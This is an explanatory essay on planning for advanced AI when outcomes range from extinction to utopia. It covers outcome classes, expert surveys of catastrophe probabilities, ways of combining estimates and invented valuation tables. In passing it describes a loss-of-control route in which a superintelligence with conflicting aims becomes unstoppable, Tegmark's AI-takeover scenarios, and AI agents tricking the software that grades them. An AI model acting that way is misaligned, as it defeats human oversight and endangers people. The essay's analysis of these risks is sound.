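# Planning for advanced AI when outcomes range from extinction to utopia

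## The range of outcomes and the planning problem

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Informed people disagree about its likely effects. Some think it could lead to human extinction or a permanently bad social order, some expect it to matter about as much as electricity did, and some hope for a future far better than any society has known. Governments, companies and charities cannot wait for the disagreement to end, because they are already choosing which research to fund, which laws to pass and which dangers to prepare for. Planning under this uncertainty means finding actions that make sense across all of these possibilities. The methods come from forecasting, moral philosophy and the analysis of other long-range problems such as climate change.

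A chart from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, part of the US central bank, shows how widely the possible outcomes differ. *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (Wynne and Derr, 2025) plots US output per person since 1870 and extends it to 2050 along four lines. The first continues the historical trend of about 1.9 per cent growth a year, which would make Americans roughly 60 per cent richer in 2050 than in 2024. The second adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade and ends only a few thousand dollars per person higher. The other two assume a "singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and change becomes rapid and unpredictable. Output per person rises off the top of the chart if machines produce everything and scarcity ends, and drops to zero if people die out.

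Richey complained in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug* that neither extreme line comes from a model or a regression. He is right, and Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and see little empirical evidence for giving either much weight. The chart is useful for showing the scale of the outcomes, but not how likely they are. Wynne and Derr also cite economists at Goldman Sachs, who estimate that the boost to annual productivity growth will be between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points for a decade. Even the top figure, if it passed fully into output per person, would leave Americans only about a third above trend, so the whole range of estimates falls in a thin band between the two extremes.

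More recent work has begun to consider outcomes above that band. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), in a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI developer Anthropic, modelled AI taking over cognitive work up to 2030. Their modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to growth, while their extreme one brings growth of 15 per cent a year, fast enough to double an economy in five years. These scenarios are illustrations from a company with a stake in the subject, but they are based on a model.

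Output per person is a poor guide to how well things go, though, because a tyranny can be as rich as a free society. Output also can't fall below zero, but the quality of people's lives can, if they would rather be unconscious than live through what is happening to them.

### Five classes of outcome

*Extinction* means that no people are left. One route is loss of control, in which developers build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) whose aims turn out to conflict with human survival. By the time anyone notices the conflict, the AI is too powerful to stop.

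*Dystopian lock-in* is a bad social or political order, run by people or by AI, that nobody can change any longer. It includes permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control over their collective future. *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes an ending in which a handful of firms control AI so completely that not even governments can challenge them. This would become lock-in if every attempt to undo the firms' control failed.

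*Limited change* is a future in which AI matters about as much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The same think tank's "Plateau" scenario describes in detail how this could happen. AI companies run out of high-quality text to train on, and adding computing power yields smaller and smaller improvements. AI agents learn to trick the software that grades their work instead of mastering the tasks. Firms need years to fit AI into complicated business processes, and investors lose patience. In the scenario, progress levels off in late 2026, but these causes do not depend on that date.

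Many economists take limited change seriously. In a Federal Reserve paper summarised by Fortune (2025), Martin Neil Baily and three co-authors compared generative AI with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. They think a noteworthy contribution to productivity is most likely, but consider a wide range of outcomes plausible. The Richmond Fed quotes both the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who finds it difficult to arrive at very large gains, and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, who sees the potential for massive ones. A technology can have a limited effect on growth and still change how people live, as electricity and the combustion engine transformed daily life while the US growth rate hardly changed.

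A *good but flawed future* is much better than today but falls far short of what was possible. For example, AI might end poverty and most disease, but the people in charge during the first hurried years might divide up resources and write rules that their descendants never revisit. Everyone would be comfortable but would miss out on most of what the technology could have done for them.

Here, "utopia" means a *near-best future*, one that achieves most of the value possible. It might come about if developers keep AI reliably under control, its benefits spread widely, and people stay free to find and correct their mistakes before committing to anything irreversible. Researchers disagree about whether such futures are rare even among good ones.

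The borders between these classes are sometimes unclear. Limited change needs a time horizon, because superintelligence may still arrive in 2090 even if AI disappoints until 2060. For many planners, limited change is therefore a long delay rather than a final result. Disasters from which people recover are also stages on the way to some other outcome. A collapse that permanently destroyed industry and left nobody in charge fits none of the five classes well, and a planner who thinks it likely should add it.

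The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. By that definition, a future in which everyone lives better than people do now can still be an existential catastrophe if it permanently falls far enough short of what was possible.

"Humanity survives" and "things go well" are different claims, because survival rules out only one of the five classes of outcome. For example, someone might give extinction a 10 per cent chance and dystopian lock-in a 30 per cent chance. That person is 90 per cent confident that humanity will survive, but gives at most a 60 per cent chance to a tolerable future, let alone a good one. Two people who are both 90 per cent confident of survival may therefore want entirely different policies. Some measures would prevent one danger by causing the other. A worldwide surveillance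 state could prevent a fatal superintelligence by permanently banning the research, but it would itself be a dystopian lock-in.

### Earlier classifications

Writers on the far future at first concentrated on extinction. Carl Sagan in 1983 and Derek Parfit in 1984 argued that it deserves priority because it would prevent all future generations from existing. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the concern to four classes of existential catastrophe: human extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realisation, in which it reaches maturity in a way that is irremediably bad; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them. Ruination shows that a future can look near-best for a long time and still end in catastrophe. Because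 Bostrom was classifying losses, his scheme doesn't distinguish among futures that go well.

The physicist Max Tegmark described twelve futures in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, and *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a few lines. The futures differ mainly in who ends up in control. In "Conquerors", AI gets rid of humanity. In "Zookeeper", it keeps some people, who lament their fate. In "Benevolent Dictator", it runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. In "Enslaved God", humans confine a superintelligence, and the result is good or bad depending on who controls it.

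The list covers good and middling futures much more fully than Bostrom's, but it leaves out the possibility that AI turns out to be less important than people thought, which is close to what Wynne and Derr consider most reasonable. In every one of the twelve scenarios where superintelligence fails to arrive, something drastic has prevented it, such as a surveillance state, a return to pre-technological life or self-destruction.

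In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sorted futures by the shape of civilisation's path over periods of up to a trillion years. Civilisation may stay roughly level, shrink through catastrophe, change course through a radical technology, or expand into space. These groups overlap, partly because AI could solve many of humanity's problems or cause mass destruction. They also found that a status quo path is unlikely to persist into the distant future. Their scheme includes limited change but gives little indication of whether a transformation would be good, which they warn can depend on subtle differences in ethics.

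| Outcome class | Bostrom | Tegmark | Baum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Human extinction | Conquerors, Self-destruction, Descendants | Catastrophe |
| Dystopian lock-in | Flawed realisation, some permanent stagnation | Zookeeper, 1984 | Technological transformation, bad version |
| Limited change | Permanent stagnation, if it never ends | No match | Status quo |
| Good but flawed | Flawed realisation, if the loss is large enough | Gatekeeper, perhaps Benevolent Dictator | Technological transformation, good version |
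| Near-best | Not a catastrophe | Perhaps the two "utopias" | Technological transformation or expansion into space |

Some of these placements are debatable. In "Descendants", AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs and do not resist. The table lists this as extinction because no humans remain. But Baum and colleagues define human civilisation to include machines that people or their descendants engineer, so by their definition civilisation continues. Planners who give a probability of "extinction" should say whether they mean the end of humans or the end of civilisation.

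### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk covers unknowns whose odds people can calculate. A casino cannot tell where a roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds and the payouts, so it can count on a profit over many spins. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can calculate the odds reliably.

Deep uncertainty is the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) gave this definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND.

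AI meets all three conditions. Planners disagree about models, since one may extrapolate from 150 years of steady growth while another uses a different theory, in which AI automates its own improvement. Even individual researchers can be divided about probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 48 per cent of the researchers who leaned towards good outcomes still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad ones. People also disagree about values, including how much suffering counts against happiness, whether animals matter for their own sake, and whether a larger population is better than a smaller one.

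Under this definition, disagreement alone makes a decision deeply uncertain, even if every party is fully confident in its own view, because the parties have to act together.

Whether to assign probabilities to these outcomes is still an open question. Climate researchers have disagreed for years about whether to do so for future emissions. Some hold that the science does not support reliable probabilities, and that publishing them gives guesses an authority they lack. Others answer that people who get no probabilities from experts will make up worse ones. The second argument seems stronger for AI, as long as the probabilities are published along with the disagreements about them, because a government that funds one precaution and not another has already weighed the odds in some way.

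### Forecasts and scenarios

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is. To use an invented number, "There is a 20 per cent chance that AI does half of today's cognitive work by 2030" is a forecast, and others can score the record of anyone who makes many such claims. A scenario is a coherent account of one possible course of events, which people use to prepare rather than to predict. The Centre for Future Generations built its five scenarios from two questions, whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor or several control the most advanced systems. It chose the scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, so that policymakers could test a law against each, which may be useful even if none of the five comes true.

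Readers get confused when they mistake a scenario for a forecast. The Dallas chart makes this easy to do because it draws an extrapolated trend, a growth estimate and two imagined extremes on the same axes, in the same kind of line. Much of Richey's irritation comes from reading all four as projections. Readers make the opposite mistake at least as often, when they find a detailed story convincing and forget that each added detail makes it less likely to come true exactly as told.

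### Why planning for the average fails

Planners who face many possible futures may plan for just one, usually the average or the most likely. This works well enough when the possible futures lie close together. If growth will be between 1.9 and 2.2 per cent, a budget built for 2 per cent will need only small corrections.

When possible outcomes are far apart, their average may not match any of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output per person in 2050 has an even chance of being zero or 3.2 times today's level. The average is 1.6 times today's level, which is about what we would get if the historical trend continued. Someone who saw only the average would expect nothing unusual, even though the two possible outcomes are extinction and much greater wealth.

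In a second invented example, a country thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI permanently displaces 2 per cent of its workers and a 20 per cent chance that it displaces 60 per cent. It has to build an income-support scheme in advance. Each percentage point of unused capacity counts as a loss of 1 unit, and each point of unmet need counts as a loss of 5, because families go without. The probability-weighted average displacement is 13.6 per cent.

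| Scheme built for (all figures invented) | Cost if 2% displaced | Cost if 60% displaced | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely case, 2% | 0 | 290 | 58.0 |
| Average case, 13.6% | 11.6 | 232 | 55.7 |
| Severe case, 60% | 58 | 0 | 46.4 |

Preparing for the severe case gives the lowest expected loss, although the preparation will probably turn out to be unnecessary. If each point of unmet need added less than 4 units of loss, the smallest scheme would do best. The average scheme is never the single best choice, whatever the two losses per point are. It would be if losses rose with the square of the error, because two moderate misses would then be better than one large one. That can be a fair description of budgets, where people can make up a shortfall later, but it does not describe extinction or lock-in, after which nobody can make up the loss.

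The last column of the table is itself an average, but calculating expected value is different from planning for the average future, and people often confuse the two. Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a planner works out how a plan performs in every future and then averages the results. Planning for the average means blending the futures first and then working out how the plan performs in the blend. If *X* is the future and *f*(*X*) is the plan's result in it, the average of *f*(*X*) generally differs from *f* of the average *X*, and the gap can be enormous when the futures are far apart. Using expected value avoids this mistake, though it has problems of its own under deep uncertainty.

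Planning for the most likely future is easier to defend, since that future at least can happen. But even the most likely future may be improbable, and the plan may depend on details that nobody thought to question. The backers of the Channel Tunnel relied on passenger forecasts that mostly ignored low-cost airlines and the chance that ferry operators would cut their prices. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, passenger numbers had still not reached the level they expected. Lempert and his co-authors make the general point that a policy tuned to a best guess "may fail in the face of inevitable surprise". People can learn from a failure like the tunnel's, where investors lost money but the trains kept running, but if a plan for advanced AI fails, there may be no chance to try again.

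Planners first estimate how likely each outcome is and judge how good or bad it would be, which includes asking how much extinction risk a large benefit could justify. They then build scenarios, choose a rule for comparing plans across them, and look for conditions under which the leading plan fails. After that they act in stages, keeping choices open where they can, and check whether they planned well.

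## Estimating how likely each outcome is

Nobody can calculate the odds of human extinction by counting past cases, so most published probabilities are people's judgements, which range from zero to 100 per cent. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because people answered different questions or because those reporting the answers combined them differently.

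### The main surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, with responses from December 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, a Hungarian news site, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake.

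AI Impacts asked researchers how likely it is that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 per cent. The mean was higher, at 18.3 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of the researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

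People often reduce this result to extinction alone. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, describes it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". But the question was broader, so a researcher who thought extinction almost impossible but feared that AI would take permanent control could also have answered 10 per cent. The answers don't separate the chance of extinction from the chance of lock-in.

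In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, the median on the same question was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. Grace and colleagues also asked about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents divided a probability of 100 per cent among five possible effects, and *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the results from 2,704 respondents. The last column below rescales the medians to add up to 100.

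| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean | Median, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 10% | 23% | 13% |
| On balance good | 25% | 29% | 33% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 21% | 27% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 7% |

The means of the researchers' estimates add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, so a planner can't use the medians as a probability distribution over outcomes. Rescaling the medians fixes the total, but the resulting probability of an extremely good future is only a little over half the mean estimate, because medians give little weight to the minority of researchers who were very hopeful.

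Many of the researchers surveyed were both hopeful and worried. Optimists made up 68 per cent of respondents, and nearly half of them also took the possibility of disaster seriously. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5 per cent chance.

These five answers match the five outcome classes only loosely. Respondents were judging a world in which high-level machine intelligence exists, so their answers don't cover the chance that AI disappoints for decades. Some respondents might call a permanent dictatorship "on balance bad" and others "extremely bad". "Extremely good" covers both a near-best future and one that is merely much better than today.

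People who specialise in these dangers give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25 per cent, the mean was 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad.

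The Forecasting Research Institute asked about extinction separately in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on shorter-range questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as roughly a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI this century. The two groups disagreed widely, with the superforecasters giving roughly a tenth of the experts' probability. Excluding a few answers of exactly zero, the middle 90 per cent of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent.

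Saeri and colleagues' own study covers much smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts used the Delphi method to rate 24 risks from AI, revising their answers over three rounds as they read one another's anonymous reasons. They estimated the chance that each risk would do catastrophic harm within five years. For AI with dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design, the mean estimate was 21.5 per cent if organisations and governments took no further precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, and a severe hurricane can cost that much. The risks also overlap, since an AI-assisted biological weapon could count under at least two of them, so adding the 24 probabilities together would count some disasters more than once.

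The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is more useful for judging limited change, because its members forecast AI's progress and effects. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster gave the same odds for 2028, and the median member of the public for 2037. In an earlier round, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises, the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That seems close to limited change, at least until 2040. But the experts disagreed widely on particulars. A quarter of them gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving, by 2040, one of the Millennium Prize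 Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less.

### Why the answers differ

Some of the variation comes from who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on AI risk answered nearly the same question that AI Impacts had asked researchers. Their mean was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. The wording had also changed slightly, people picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced for two more years.

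Selection may affect the researcher surveys too, since nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not take part. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, estimated the possible effect on the 2023 round in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If researchers who worry about AI are three times as likely to reply as those who don't, and 40 per cent of respondents give at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or something similarly bad, the true share among all researchers is only about 20 per cent. The same correction would reduce the 2024 figure from 51 per cent to about 26 per cent, which is still a quarter of the field. The survey may also understate concern, because it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to.

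The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023 the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The date for every *occupation* was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, yet they were 69 years apart. In 2024 the dates were 2042 and 2098, still 56 years apart. A planner who wants to know how long limited change might last could get either answer from the same people, depending on which question they were asked.

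Answers to the extinction question have been steadier. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods points out that each respondent who finished the 2023 survey considered outcomes like extinction in two separate questions. The median was 5 per cent for three of the four versions of the question and 10 per cent for the other. Prompting people about extinction at all may have a larger effect. In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers described by Portfolio.hu, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. Both results can be true, since a person may give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something that seems certain to happen.

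Readers can also mistake what a survey measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of members would eventually say that "rapid" progress best described AI in 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent. An update to *Introducing LEAP* explains that the Institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress and then corrected it. The two are very different. If every expert were sure that exactly 23 per cent of the panel would vote for "rapid", they would all give "rapid" no chance of winning a majority.

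Time horizons cause a similar problem. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from three people in the industry. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gives extinction a chance of more than 10 per cent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50 per cent, without a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These estimates aren't directly comparable because each has a different deadline or condition. Summaries can also lose these details. The one at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed Hubinger's "next decade" to "this decade", which shortens the period from ten years to about four.

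A longer period can only raise the probability of extinction, so a 5 per cent chance within a century means at least a 5 per cent chance over all time. A more precise conversion requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time. If the yearly risk stayed constant, a 10 per cent chance within a decade would become about 54 per cent by 2100. If nearly all the risk came in the few years after superintelligence arrived, the probability by 2100 might be barely higher than 10 per cent.

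Estimates also depend on whether the respondent assumes that advanced AI will arrive. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it does arrive, a 15 per cent chance of killing everyone. The overall probability is 0.6 × 0.15, or 9 per cent. A newspaper could accurately report this person's estimate as either 9 or 15 per cent.

Finally, forecasters may already be assuming that people will react to the danger. Saeri and colleagues dealt with this by asking experts for two sets of estimates. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments added no new precautions, but only five risks stayed above 10 per cent with practical precautions in place. Most surveys ask for a single number and leave respondents to decide what to assume about everyone else's actions. Someone who says 5 per cent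 because governments will probably step in may agree completely with someone who says 20 per cent because they took the question to mean that governments won't. If a government saw only the 5 per cent and cancelled its precautions, it would remove the reason the estimate was low.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three advisers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The mean is 20.3 per cent and the median is 10 per cent. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), which gives 1/99, 1/9 and 1. The cube root of their product, 1/891, is about 0.104, which converts back to a probability of 0.104/1.104, or 9.4 per cent.

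The choice of method can change the policy. If a precaution is worth its cost only when the risk is above 15 per cent, a government using the mean would pay for it, and one using either of the other methods would not.

The mean makes sense if the planner thinks that one adviser is right but has no idea which. Each number then has a one in three chance of being correct, and the mean gives the right expected loss. The mean is much more sensitive to high estimates than to low ones. If the lowest adviser said 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 9.4 to 2.2 per cent. The geometric mean gives a lot of weight to the difference between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand, which is reasonable if the low adviser has thought hard about it. But a single answer of zero makes the whole result zero, and some people do answer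 zero. The median ignores how far away the extreme answers are, so it can't be distorted by one wild guess, but it also can't reflect one well-founded warning.

Medians can also exaggerate change. Between 2023 and 2024 the researchers' median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, while their mean rose by only about an eighth, from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one popular answer to the next.

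The mean is probably the best single summary for planning, but only if everyone answered the same question. The tournament's 3 per cent is for extinction from AI, while the safety leaders' 34 per cent is for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, so averaging them would mix answers to different questions. It is safer to keep the individual answers and check whether the plan changes with the method of combining them.

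### Whether the numbers can guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, but humanity has no record of encounters with superintelligence. An astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, but there is no comparable theory for predicting whether today's AI systems will lead to human extinction. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a person who says 10 per cent judges better than one who says 0.1 per cent. Forecasters who have done well on short-range questions might not do well on this one.

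In the Scripps News report *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A 10 per cent chance of extinction is hard to falsify, since survival is compatible with it and extinction would leave nobody to record the result. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, a forum essay, proposes dismissing long-range forecasts that come with low confidence, and asks how much individual liberty people should give up because of them. The question is fair, because a government that restricts what people may build owes them a reason they can examine, and a survey median is a weak reason.

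Some researchers decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction or a comparable loss of control is by 2050. Three mathematics professors answered between 60 and 80 per cent, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said that people know far too little to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

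The main reply to the objection that the probability of a catastrophe is unknowable is that any plan implies a judgement about it anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that a precaution costs 1 billion dollars and would cut the probability of a catastrophe by a tenth, and that the government values the loss from that catastrophe at 1,000 billion dollars. If the probability is 1 per cent, the expected loss is 10 billion dollars and the precaution saves a tenth of that, which equals its cost. The precaution is therefore worth buying if the probability is above 1 per cent. A government that declines to pay because the probability is unknowable has made the same choice as one that is sure it is below 1 per cent. In practice, refusing to use numbers often favours whatever the government was already doing.

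This reply is correct but limited. The government's choice shows only whether it is acting as if the probability were above or below 1 per cent, and it doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. The government might also be following a rule that needs no probabilities. It can still compare the threshold with the range of estimates. If every serious estimate is above 1 per cent, the precaution is worth taking, and the unreliability of each number hardly matters. But if the estimates run from 0.1 to 20 per cent, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is a serious one, because the government would have to decide whom to believe before it could act.

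Much of the disagreement is about what probability to start from when the evidence is thin. The forum post *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* and one of its commenters each put the burden of proof on the other side. The post holds that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1 per cent chance of superintelligence within five years. The commenter replies that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade, so anyone who expects it soon needs evidence.

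Others disagree because they have different views of how AI research works. The forecasting group AI Futures Project wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* in response to Narayanan and Kapoor's wider view that AI is a normal technology. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a continuing loop within 2 to 10 years, and considers this its biggest disagreement with them. Evidence about that loop would do more to narrow the disagreement than another survey of how likely people think each outcome is.

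### When everyone gives the same number

An estimate of 10 per cent has become common. It was the researchers' median in 2024, and Hubinger gave it as a lower bound in September 2026. The same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He added that nobody knows how to estimate it, as the International Business Times reported in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These estimates do not independently confirm one another. The researchers were judging extinction or disempowerment without a deadline, while Hubinger and Hinton were talking about extinction within ten years. Hinton also did not claim to have calculated his figure independently.

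Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are an extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers AI Impacts' 2023 question word for word, five times each. The median answer was 10.0 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. For the researchers who had answered the same question, that range was 0 to 70 per cent. Someone who consulted a dozen chatbots could easily and mistakenly conclude that informed opinion had settled on about 10 per cent.

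Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Their training texts overlap and may include the surveys themselves, and 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, polls, experts or forecasters. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but their estimates were no higher. The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave somewhat higher estimates. Kauk accepts that the models may have some information about their own abilities, but says the results do not show it.

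Such agreement can be weak evidence if the models' errors are correlated. If *n* estimates have equally large errors, and the correlation between any two of those errors is *r*, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.9, chosen for illustration, 241 models are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about two.

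People also influence one another. Some attendees of the February summit had read the same widely shared memos before answering the survey. The experts in the Delphi study read one another's reasons by design, which can correct misunderstandings but also makes their final answers less independent. Before counting a second source as confirmation of the first, a planner should find out whether its authors had seen the first and whether they had evidence that the first group lacked.

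### What to write down

A planner needs a probability range for each outcome class, the source of each range and a note of what would change it. The record should also give the date by which the outcome would occur and the policies the estimates assume. The example below uses invented percentages for outcomes by 2075 and assumes that governments add no major new precautions.

| Outcome class | Range | Working figure | Main source | What would change it |
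|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1–15% | 5% | The tournament, with the researcher surveys as a rough upper guide | Evidence that developers can or can't control highly capable systems |
| Dystopian lock-in | 5–30% | 15% | The researcher surveys, and Saeri and colleagues on the centralisation of power | Control of the leading systems passing to fewer or more groups |
| Limited change | 15–50% | 30% | The expert panel and economists' growth estimates | AI research stalling, or starting to speed itself up |
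| Good but flawed future | 20–55% | 38% | The "good" answers in the 2023 survey | Evidence about how widely the benefits will spread |
| Near-best future | 2–25% | 12% | The planner's own judgement | Better arguments about how rare such futures are |

No survey supports the number in the last row, because none separates near-best futures from other good ones. The planner should say so, since the number will otherwise look as well supported as the rest. The split between extinction and lock-in is also partly guesswork, because the researcher surveys combine the two.

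The tops of the ranges don't have to add up to 100 per cent, but the working figures do, so a planner who tests a plan against a 15 per cent chance of extinction has to take the extra 10 points from other outcomes. If the points come from limited change, the planner is assuming that AI advances faster than expected. If they come from the two good futures, the assumption is that AI advances at the expected speed but developers are worse at controlling it. Slowing AI down might help more in the first case, and better research on control might help more in the second.

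## Judging how good or bad each outcome would be

Two governments can agree on how likely each outcome is and still want to fund different things. One may think that any free and prosperous future is nearly as good as the best possible one, while the other thinks such a future would waste most of what humanity could have had. A planner therefore needs to assign each class of outcome a value as well as a probability, and check whether changing those values changes the choice of plan.

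### What the values mean

Because people can't measure the worth of a future directly, *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, values futures by the gambles people would accept in exchange for them. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the "best feasible future", defined as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, a value of 1. A near-best future is worth at least 0.9. If someone finds a future exactly as good as an 80 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 20 per cent chance of extinction, its value to them is 0.8.

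On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 100, futures worse than extinction get negative values. To value a dystopian lock-in, a planner can imagine a gamble between it and the best future, then judge what probability *p* of the best future would make the gamble as good as extinction. The lock-in is then worth −100*p*/(1 − *p*), which is −20 if *p* is one in six and −100 if *p* is one in two.

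In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fin Moorhouse warns that expressing value as a fraction of the best possible future makes futures with low positive scores sound barren, even though they can be wonderful places to live. A world far happier than today's could score close to zero if the best feasible future is vastly better still.

### Three plans, three scales

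Suppose, with invented odds, that extinction has a 10 per cent chance, lock-in 10 per cent, limited change 35 per cent, a good but flawed future 40 per cent and a near-best future 5 per cent. A government can afford one of three plans:

- Plan A takes two percentage points from extinction and spreads them over the other four classes in proportion to their odds.
- Plan B moves two points from lock-in to the good but flawed future.
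- Plan C moves two points from the good but flawed future to the near-best one.

The table gives the gain in expected value from each plan under three scales. The values are for extinction, lock-in, limited change, the good but flawed future and the near-best future, in that order.

| Scale (all figures invented) | Values | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0, −20, 50, 80, 100 | 1.17 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
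| Demanding | 0, −10, 1, 5, 100 | 0.14 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Suffering-weighted | 0, −100, 1, 5, 100 | −0.06 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

On the generous scale, Plan B does best because it moves probability across the widest gap, 100 units from −20 to 80. Plan A moves it from 0 to 58.3, the average value of the futures in which people survive, calculated as (10 × −20 + 35 × 50 + 40 × 80 + 5 × 100)/90. Two per cent of 58.3 is 1.17. Plan C moves probability only 20 units, from 80 to 100.

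On the demanding scale, the good but flawed future is worth 5 instead of 80. Plan C's step grows from 20 units to 95, which moves it from last place to first. Plan B's step shrinks to 15 units, because people who escape lock-in arrive in a future worth very little. Plan A does worst because the average surviving future is now worth only 7.1.

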